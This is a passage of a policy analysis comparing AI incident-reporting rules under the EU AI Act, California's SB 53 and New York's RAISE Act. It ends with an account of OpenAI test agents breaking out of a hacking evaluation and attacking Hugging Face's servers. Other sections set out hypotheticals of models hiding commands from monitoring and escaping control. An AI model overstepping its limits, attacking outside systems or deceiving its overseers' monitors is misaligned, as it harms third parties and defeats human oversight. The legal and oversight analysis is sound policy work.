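Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 73, and that definition concerns an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. A model is only one component of a system and needs others, such as a user interface, before anyone can use it. The definition is fairly easy to apply to the chatbot that gave wrong advice about medicines, because the chatbot is a system, its malfunction led to a hospital stay, and the model produced the advice. To apply the definition to models, the Code uses the test of whether the model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly.

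The wording is harder to apply when a model does damage during its developer's internal testing, because there is no product or customer. A model combined with tools, instructions and network access is arguably still an AI system, since the Act's definition does not require a system to have been sold. The requirement of harm may be the greater obstacle. If a model enters another company's servers and copies passwords, it is not obvious which of the four harms has occurred. Bastians and Herbosch consider OpenAI's July 2026 breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

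### Models that are not on the market

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models had reached real companies' systems during tests, which made the question of whether Article 55 covers unreleased models urgent. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

The argument against coverage starts from the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. The commentary on 虎嗅网 therefore argues that the duties for these models, including incident reporting, apply only once a model is on the market. Article 2(8) supports this reading because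 it exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer for the AI Office might argue that this exception covers a test that spilled over into real companies, but it seems to have been written for planned trials rather than escapes.

The harm threshold already excludes any test whose effects stay inside the laboratory. This weakens a further, practical objection, that a duty to report every alarming result might discourage developers from some of the tests they now run, in which they switch off safeguards to see what a model will do.

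Those who think the reporting duty covers incidents before a model's release can cite Recital 115, under which a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Article 55, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Providers must also notify the Commission as soon as they expect a model to exceed the computing threshold, which will often be before release. Signatories of the Code have committed to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

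None of this quite overrides the definitions. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. Companies also keep developing their models after release, by retraining and adjusting them, so Recital 115 makes sense even if it concerns only models already on the market.

Whether Article 55 covers an unreleased model may depend on which pre-training run it came from. Under the guidelines, as PPC Land describes them, everything a provider develops from the same pre-training run is part of one model's lifecycle. If a company sells a chatbot in the EU and tests a more capable version from the same run, the test version is arguably part of a model that is already on the market. The Code supports this reading, because it counts a model's most advanced versions, and those with few safeguards, as part of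 the model. A model from a new pre-training run has no such link to the market, so the case for covering it before release is much weaker.

Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's examples, which Freshfields lists, include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats such use as placing a model on the market. A model that screens a public chatbot's conversations for abuse would probably qualify, even if no customer had access to it, but one used only in experiments would not. Models that write a company's code or help to train its next model are a less clear case, because it is uncertain how directly a product must depend on such work for it to count as "essential".

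This middle group is likely to grow. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, gives the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors as a main reason why it matters whether the Act covers in-house models, since much of that work happens inside companies. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. GovAI proposes removing the doubt by expressly including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use in reporting laws.

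The AI Office may first learn of a pre-release incident when the company releases the model. A signatory must give the AI Office a safety report by the time it places a model on the market, and the risk assessment behind that report must take account of serious incidents and near misses. A company that never releases the model doesn't have to file the report.

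## California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers a frontier model's development and internal use as well as its release, so the European dispute over unreleased models hardly arises in California. The act's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York later adopted, leaves out most property damage and almost every event in which nobody is hurt.

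### The four alternatives

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of four descriptions in the act, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces:

- someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury"
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm
- people lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers a bodily injury
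- a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its own developer, under several further conditions

The descriptions of tampered weights and loss of control both require that someone be killed or injured, but the injury need not be serious. A broken finger would be enough, but a psychological illness or an emptied bank account probably would not. The act does not define "loss of control", so the term could cover any model that ignores an order to stop, or only one that escapes its developer's systems.

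A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
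- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

If a criminal gang directs a model through each step of a cyberattack, the attack is not on this list, however much damage it does. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from information that people could have found elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Data and other intangible property count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

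The word "foreseeable" is odd in a rule about reporting disasters, though it makes sense in one about planning for risks. A developer could argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen was never a "catastrophic risk" and so did not have to be reported under this heading. The developer would still have to report the event if the model was out of control and someone died.

Deception is the only alternative that requires no harm at all, but all of these conditions have to hold:

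1. The model is a frontier model.
2. It uses deceptive techniques. Breaking through a control openly would not count.
3. It directs them against the frontier developer, so deceiving only a customer is not enough.
4. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
5. It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
6. The manner of the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

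The exception for evaluations is fairly narrow. It does not apply if a model deceives the monitoring system during a test of its coding skill, because the test was not meant to provoke deception. The condition about catastrophic risk excludes far more incidents. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception increased the risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the act gives no baseline for the comparison. If the developer decides that the risk has not increased, the state may never learn of the incident.

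### How the thresholds rose

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Reportable incidents could include the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request, even if no one had been harmed.

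In the passages quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom objected that the vetoed bill singled out the largest models, did not account for where people used them, and lacked an empirical basis. The incident duty does not seem to have been the reason for the veto. A working group that Newsom then convened recommended mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. In July 2025 Wiener added a reporting duty to SB 53, which until then had been about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

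The July draft was much broader than the final act:

| Event | Reportable under the draft of 8 July 2025 | Reportable under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
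| Model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always | Only if the manner shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |

The casualty threshold is the only one that fell, from 100 to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, told Wiener at a hearing that a hundred "seems like a lot", according to SF Public Press. Amendments in the committee's July analysis lowered the number. They also added a fifth kind of incident that developers would have had to report, in which a model first reached one of the danger thresholds in its developer's own safety plan. The final act omits this requirement, which would have warned the state of a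 new capability before anyone misused it.

Most of the other cuts appeared in the printed bill by 5 September. The committee's September analysis lists limiting some categories to actual harm among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Some of the cuts closely match published objections. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the draft's definition of catastrophic risk contradictory because it covered both a single incident and a "scheme, or course of conduct". The coalition also objected that existing software could "assist in a cyberattack". The act contains neither phrase.

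The coalition called some of the reporting triggers vague and said that a developer could not feasibly report incidents in systems that other companies controlled. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that including abstract risks, such as a model evading human control, would expose companies to investigation over what a model might do. The new condition on deception does little to answer that objection because it adds another judgement about what might happen.

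It is less clear who asked for the injury condition on stolen weights. Wiener's spokesman told SF Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had discussed the changes. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with the trade group TechNet. When the outlet asked who had made each edit and why, Wiener's staff said they could not answer.

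There was a case for narrowing the July wording, which covered any unauthorised access to weights, even by an engineer who opened a file without permission. Many such reports could have distracted the state from serious thefts. But an injury requirement also excludes serious thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of the bill, pointed out that someone with full control of a stolen model can remove its safeguards through further training. A warning would help most at the time of the theft, before anyone has used the model to cause harm.

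The act's chapter on whistleblowers keeps a broader definition of a critical safety incident. This definition also includes tampering with weights that damages property, and it covers models below the computing threshold. It helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not widen the developer's duty to report.

### Filing a report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report has four items:

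- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

SB 53 requires much less in a report than the EU's Code of Practice does. The report does not have to identify a root cause and, like the EU's template, it leaves out exposure. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

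The act does not specify how much a developer must know before it has "discovered" an incident. Suppose a developer learns on 10 March that an agent running on its model has injured someone, and finds in its logs on 25 March that the agent had ignored an order to stop. The report is due on 25 March if learning of the injury counts as discovery, or on 9 April if discovery also requires the evidence from the logs. The Chamber of Commerce coalition wanted more flexibility because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. The act lets developers amend their reports, which meets much of that concern.

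If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The committee's analysis treats this notice as an addition to the 15-day report. However, the 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. The theft of a model's weights does not meet that definition until it has led to death or injury, so the developer would not have to give 24-hour notice even if it learned that someone was about to use the stolen weights in an attack.

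Members of the public can also report incidents. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. It may let developers instead follow a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if the federal reports never go to California.

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision does not apply to them. The act does not expressly require anyone to monitor for incidents, but large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to incidents, and they can face the same penalty for breaking it. A large developer that promised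 specific monitoring in its framework would therefore have a legal reason to carry it out.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature said it exempted them because they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. The attorney general and the Office may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

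From 1 January 2027 the Office must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters points out that the public will not learn from these reports which models were involved. The state's listing, the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed so far.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

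Large frontier developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the Office in writing. The July draft would have required developers to publish the assessments. The final act instead requires confidential summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may read.

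The state could learn from these summaries about dangers that produce no incident reports. If a company's engineers found that an unreleased model often tried to get around restrictions, they might decide that no single attempt met the definition of deception. The company could still include the pattern in its assessment of what the model might do inside the company. The state could then compare summaries from one quarter to the next to see whether the company thinks the risk is growing.

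How useful the summaries are depends largely on the companies. The act does not specify what a summary must contain, so a company can leave out the number of failed controls, the number of tasks the model performed or the share of the model's activity that the company monitored. It could write only that it assessed the risk and found it acceptable. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection, but it does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

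The Chamber of Commerce coalition thought reporting every three months was unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. That risk is real, since a detailed account of how a company's controls fail would be useful to an attacker. The risk could also lead companies to write summaries too general for the state to learn much from them.

### Four invented events

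If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft. The weights may be worth more than $1 billion, and intangible property counts, but the definition of catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something on the list, and in this case a human stole the weights. If the thief later uses the copy to injure someone, the theft can become a critical safety incident, but the developer may have little chance of learning about the injury because the copy runs on computers the developer cannot monitor. A company that signed the EU's Code has promised to report such a theft within five days if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

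In the second event, a model that nobody is supervising attacks a payment company and causes $900 million in damage. The conduct is on the list, but the damage is $100 million below the threshold. The developer could still have to report the attack if the model had deceived the developer in the way the act describes, or if losing control of the model had also led to an injury, for example because a hospital's systems failed. The July draft would have required developers to report any loss of control that damaged property, whatever the amount.

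The amount of damage may also be uncertain for months. An early estimate of $700 million might rise to $1.1 billion once the payment company has counted lost data and the cost of restoring its systems. The act does not require the developer to estimate the damage, or to report an attack because the damage might exceed $1 billion. A developer that waits for the victims' figures could therefore file long after the attack and still argue that it met the deadline.

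An injury to one person can be enough to require a report. If an agent running on a frontier model controls a warehouse vehicle, ignores an order to stop and breaks a worker's wrist, the developer probably has to report it, even though the same definition doesn't cover the $900 million attack.

Even the warehouse case is open to dispute. If the vehicle's own software failed to pass on the order, nobody lost control of the model. If a customer had retrained the model, the developer might argue that it was no longer one of "its" frontier models, a point the Chamber of Commerce coalition had asked the legislature to clarify. The warehouse, which knows about the injury, has no duty under SB 53 to tell the developer.

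In the last event, a developer's own engineers are using a frontier model for ordinary coding when it disguises a forbidden command, apparently so that the company's monitoring system will not flag it. The model has deceived its developer outside any test, but the developer must report this only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The company could argue that the model was only taking a shortcut to finish a software task, which has nothing to do with mass casualties. A state official could reply that a model able to hide a harmless command could also hide a dangerous one. Both positions are reasonable, but the company decides first, and it can avoid a report by taking the narrower view. The July draft would have required a report whichever view the company took. The act would also not require a report if the model had deceived only a customer's monitoring system.

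### The first year

The Office of Emergency Services explains the act on its cybersecurity centre's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The bill's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), estimated that the Office's new work might cost in the low millions of dollars a year. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the working group's report, told CalMatters that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. His research group had found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly produced incident reports.

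Within weeks, a watchdog alleged that OpenAI had broken the act when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can see a model's release, but they would find it much harder to discover that a company had failed to report an incident, since both the incident and the report would normally be confidential.

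The state said that the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, did not meet the reporting threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thought choosing a narrower law was a mistake.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI urged Newsom to harmonise state rules with national and emerging global standards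 (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI's proposal concerns what a model could do, whether or not an injury occurs, so it would address part of the act's main gap. But a duty to monitor would produce new incident reports only if the legislature also changed what developers have to report. The proposed wording is also narrow. It would not cover a model that hid a command from its own developer or a person who stole weights, and it might not cover an attack that destroyed data without exposing any.

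Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, questioned OpenAI's motives. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but allowed that the safeguards might also be necessary. That concern is probably limited for now, since SF Public Press counted only five companies subject to SB 53 in 2025. Nathan Calvin, who has tracked OpenAI's dealings over the bill, welcomed the request, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. He wrote that the idea of a model being dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

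The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and California appears not to have amended the definition of an incident by early December. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom gave the order in September. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws could bring more outside scrutiny, but neither is about incident reporting.

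On 18 November the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not specify which additional incidents developers would have to report. The legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, and the yearly review that SB 53 requires may not prompt it to do so, because the review covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that one.

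## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's SB 53. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined it differently, and would have required developers to report several kinds of event that had harmed nobody, if they were evidence that a disaster had become more likely.

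### The definition of June 2025

The June bill called a reportable event a "safety incident". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), this meant either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four other kinds of event:

- a frontier model autonomously does something that no user asked for
- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escape or leak by accident
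- a technical or administrative control fails critically
- someone uses a frontier model without authorisation

These four kinds of event counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it.

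Without the condition about risk, the list would have covered many trivial events, such as an agent reformatting a spreadsheet without being told to. The bill did not specify how large the increase in risk had to be, so developers would have had much the same discretion as SB 53 gives them over deception. But they would have been judging the danger that an event revealed, and might have had to report it before anyone was hurt.

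In other respects the June bill was narrower than the final act. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whereas the act requires every frontier developer to report incidents. The bill also required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in the harm. The amended act dropped both tests, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

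### The four invented events again

The events from the discussion of SB 53 come out differently under the two versions:

| Event | Bill of June 2025 | Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable |
| An unsupervised model attacks a payment company and causes $900 million in damage | Reportable | Not reportable, unless it also involves an injury or deception of the developer |
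| An agent ignores an order to stop a warehouse vehicle and breaks a worker's wrist | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| A model disguises a forbidden command from its developer's monitoring system | Open to dispute | Open to dispute, under a stricter test |

The theft was on the June list, so the only question would have been whether it increased the risk of critical harm. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could hardly have denied that the theft increased that risk. If the model had been weaker, the developer might have argued that the thief had gained little.

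The $900 million attack falls short of critical harm under the June bill too. However, a model that has just done that much damage without supervision might well do $1 billion next time, so the attack would be very strong evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer would also have had no reason to wait for the victims' final figures, because the duty to report would not have depended on the exact amount.

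By contrast, the earlier definition probably would not have covered the warehouse accident, because one broken wrist is weak evidence that a hundred people might die, unless the same fault affects thousands of vehicles. The signed act covers it because someone lost control of a model and a worker was injured. By changing the definition, New York gained reports of some small accidents but lost warnings of much larger dangers.

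Under the June bill, the disguised command could have counted as behaviour that nobody requested or, if the monitoring system missed it, as a failed control. The developer and the state could still have disagreed about whether a hidden command was evidence of a higher risk of disaster, but the bill required only an "increased" risk, while the act requires a "materially increased" one. The bill also did not require that the model deceive its own developer, so it could have covered a model that hid a command from a customer.

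### How New York came to copy California

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the June bill. They based their argument, which the New York State Senate published, partly on OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. They wanted the largest developers to plan for such dangers before a disaster happened.

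Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair complaint about the bill's definition of an incident, which starts from any behaviour nobody requested. California's definition is more specific, but much of its narrowness comes from requiring an injury. A definition can be specific without that requirement. For example, California's draft of July 2025 made every theft of model weights reportable.

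Industry had a further reason to prefer California's text, because with two definitions a developer would have had to analyse the same event twice within New York's three-day deadline. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment because it reduced "patchwork policy" for companies that operate across state lines.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards. Governor Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated this as her best offer, and the talks stalled for a time. The sponsors then got the 72-hour deadline restored, along with a new oversight office and some stricter wording on safety plans. They gave up the bill's original definition of an incident, a ban on releasing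 models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a test that determined which companies were covered by how much they spent on computing.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order that aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The agreed amendments followed on 27 March 2026. Bores told Route Fifty that the result proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". New York went further than California on the deadline and the oversight, but not on what counts as an incident.

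### What New York kept

The amended act, published by the New York State Senate, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its own conclusion if the facts it already has would persuade a reasonable person. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery but does not define discovery.

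Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay for the office in proportionate shares. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid their share. The office can fine them $1,000 for each day a statement is missing.

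A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million. As in California, smaller frontier developers must report but do not face this penalty. Size is measured by revenue, so the attorney general could not use this provision to fine a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers if it failed to report an incident.

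New York also has a stronger position than California if a federal reporting system appears. Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, but New York requires developers to send it a copy of each report when they file it federally. The standard can be a law or a guidance document. A developer that chose to follow designated guidance but failed to meet it would break New York law, even if the guidance was voluntary at the federal level. New York may soon have a federal process to designate. In October 2026, as Hoefer describes, a White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents.

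### When 72 hours makes a difference

The shorter deadline helps only once an event meets the definition. The table follows the warehouse accident and the stolen weights through 2027, assuming that the developer learns of each on 3 March:

| Date | Warehouse accident | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The vehicle breaks a worker's wrist | An intruder copies the weights |
| 3 March | The warehouse gives the developer evidence that the model ignored an order to stop | The developer discovers the theft |
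| 6 March | New York's report is due | A report would probably have been due under the June 2025 bill, but none is due under the act |
| 18 March | California's report is due | No report is due |
| 20 May | | A criminal uses the copy to injure someone |
| 30 May | | The developer learns of the injury and its link to the theft |
| 2 June | | New York's report is due |
| 14 June | | California's report is due |

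In both cases New York's report is due 12 days before California's. For the warehouse, that might be early enough to warn other users of the same agent. For the theft, New York's report is due 88 days after the June bill would probably have required one, and by then someone has been hurt. If the developer never connects the injury with the stolen copy, no report is due at all. No report is due for the $900 million attack either, however long the deadline is.

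New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The New York rule has the same limit, so it does not help with the theft before 20 May.

### Preparing for January 2027

Hochul announced the new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), early in 2026 (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). It did not get its first full-time employee until September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 10 November, DIGIT opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January.

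A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the attorney general's office, was to lead it. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James had already invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially, which Laguerre (2026) described in September in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*. Such tips could matter a good deal because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company decided not to report something. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has no separate chapter on whistleblowers.

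DIGIT appears not to have proposed any rules on incident reports by early December. The act itself requires the reports to include only the same four items as California's law. But DIGIT has a general power to make rules, a power that Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts with the position of California's agency. The act specifically mentions "additional reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident.

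DIGIT could probably use this power to require developers to report the root cause of an incident, how they found the incident, and how many tasks the model had performed. The last two would help in estimating how likely incidents are to be reported and how much the model was used, problems the other laws leave largely unsolved. A rule could not widen the definition of a critical safety incident, because the definition is in the act, which only the legislature can change.

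It is less clear whether DIGIT could require a separate report on events outside the definition, such as a list of thefts of model weights. The act's examples of additional requirements are not exhaustive, which supports a broad reading. A developer could answer that the legislature passed such a duty in June 2025 and then removed it, and that an agency should not restore it in another form. The act also says only that the office "may consider" additional requirements, which is a weak basis for a new duty.

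From 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, in which it can also recommend changes to the act. Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright have already proposed changes in a second bill, introduced at the end of October 2026. It would require companies to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This would restore the main idea of the June 2025 definition, that a change in risk can be reportable before any harm. The bill would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, which would bring in rich laboratories with little revenue. State-licensed examiners would also check companies' own risk assessments, so the state would depend less on each company's view of whether its risk had increased.

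A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, takes a similar approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it.

### Sharing reports among states

California, New York and Illinois will each receive confidential reports about the same few companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal suits New York because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator.

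New York's act seems to let DIGIT share reports with other states. DIGIT may pass incident reports, and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the act does not limit these to New York bodies. If a developer reported an incident to New York within 72 hours, California could receive the report well before its own deadline. A state with no reporting law could also learn of an incident that affected its residents.

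Confidentiality is the main difficulty with sharing reports. The act exempts shared reports from New York's public records law, but another state's law might still require that state to disclose them. New York might also share its reports without receiving California's, because SB 53's list of permitted recipients does not plainly include other states. As long as the states use essentially the same definition of an incident, exchanging incident reports would spread news of incidents faster but would not reveal the thefts and attacks that none of the states requires developers to report. The quarterly summaries might reveal more.

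### Open models and agents below the compute line

Every version of New York's law starts from the amount of computing used to train a model. In an October 2026 memo, which they summarise in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this is the wrong starting point for AI agents. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. By that standard, the hospital's scheduling agent could count as risky even if it ran on a small model, because it had permission to delete patients' appointments.

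Matias and Zhang's most worrying example is a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto, which showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices, and let it adapt its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm using a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, no developer would have to report it to New York. The act would cover the developer of a larger open model, but that developer might not know about the attack, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and run agents as well as the firms that train models.

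The June 2025 bill went a small way towards this. It covered some models that a developer had trained on the output of a frontier model, even if the new model itself used less computing, provided that training it had cost more than $5 million. The signed act has no such provision. (The summary by Matias and Zhang credits the act with regular audits, which were in an early print of the bill and are not in the signed text, but their argument about computing thresholds does not depend on this.)

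The compute threshold has the practical advantage of keeping the number of companies small enough for a new office to supervise. Matias and Zhang count hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and many of the businesses that use them have no safety staff and no agreed standard for what an incident is. The memo therefore recommends common standards and systems that make reporting cheaper. Requiring every such business to report would still produce far more reports than DIGIT could read, so the duty would probably have to start with agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move money or control machinery.

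## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No human had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI did not realise what they had done until a week after the attack ended. The breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so it is hard to tell whether it falls under laws that mostly require reports of death, injury and catastrophe.

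### The breach and its discovery

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the breach.

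Warning signs appeared for weeks before the breach. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message on the agents' improvised "message board" to 12 May, during a training run in which the agents should have been working alone. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

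The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and soon had a new message board. The fullest account of what happened there is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

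Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and copied four private code repositories. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized".

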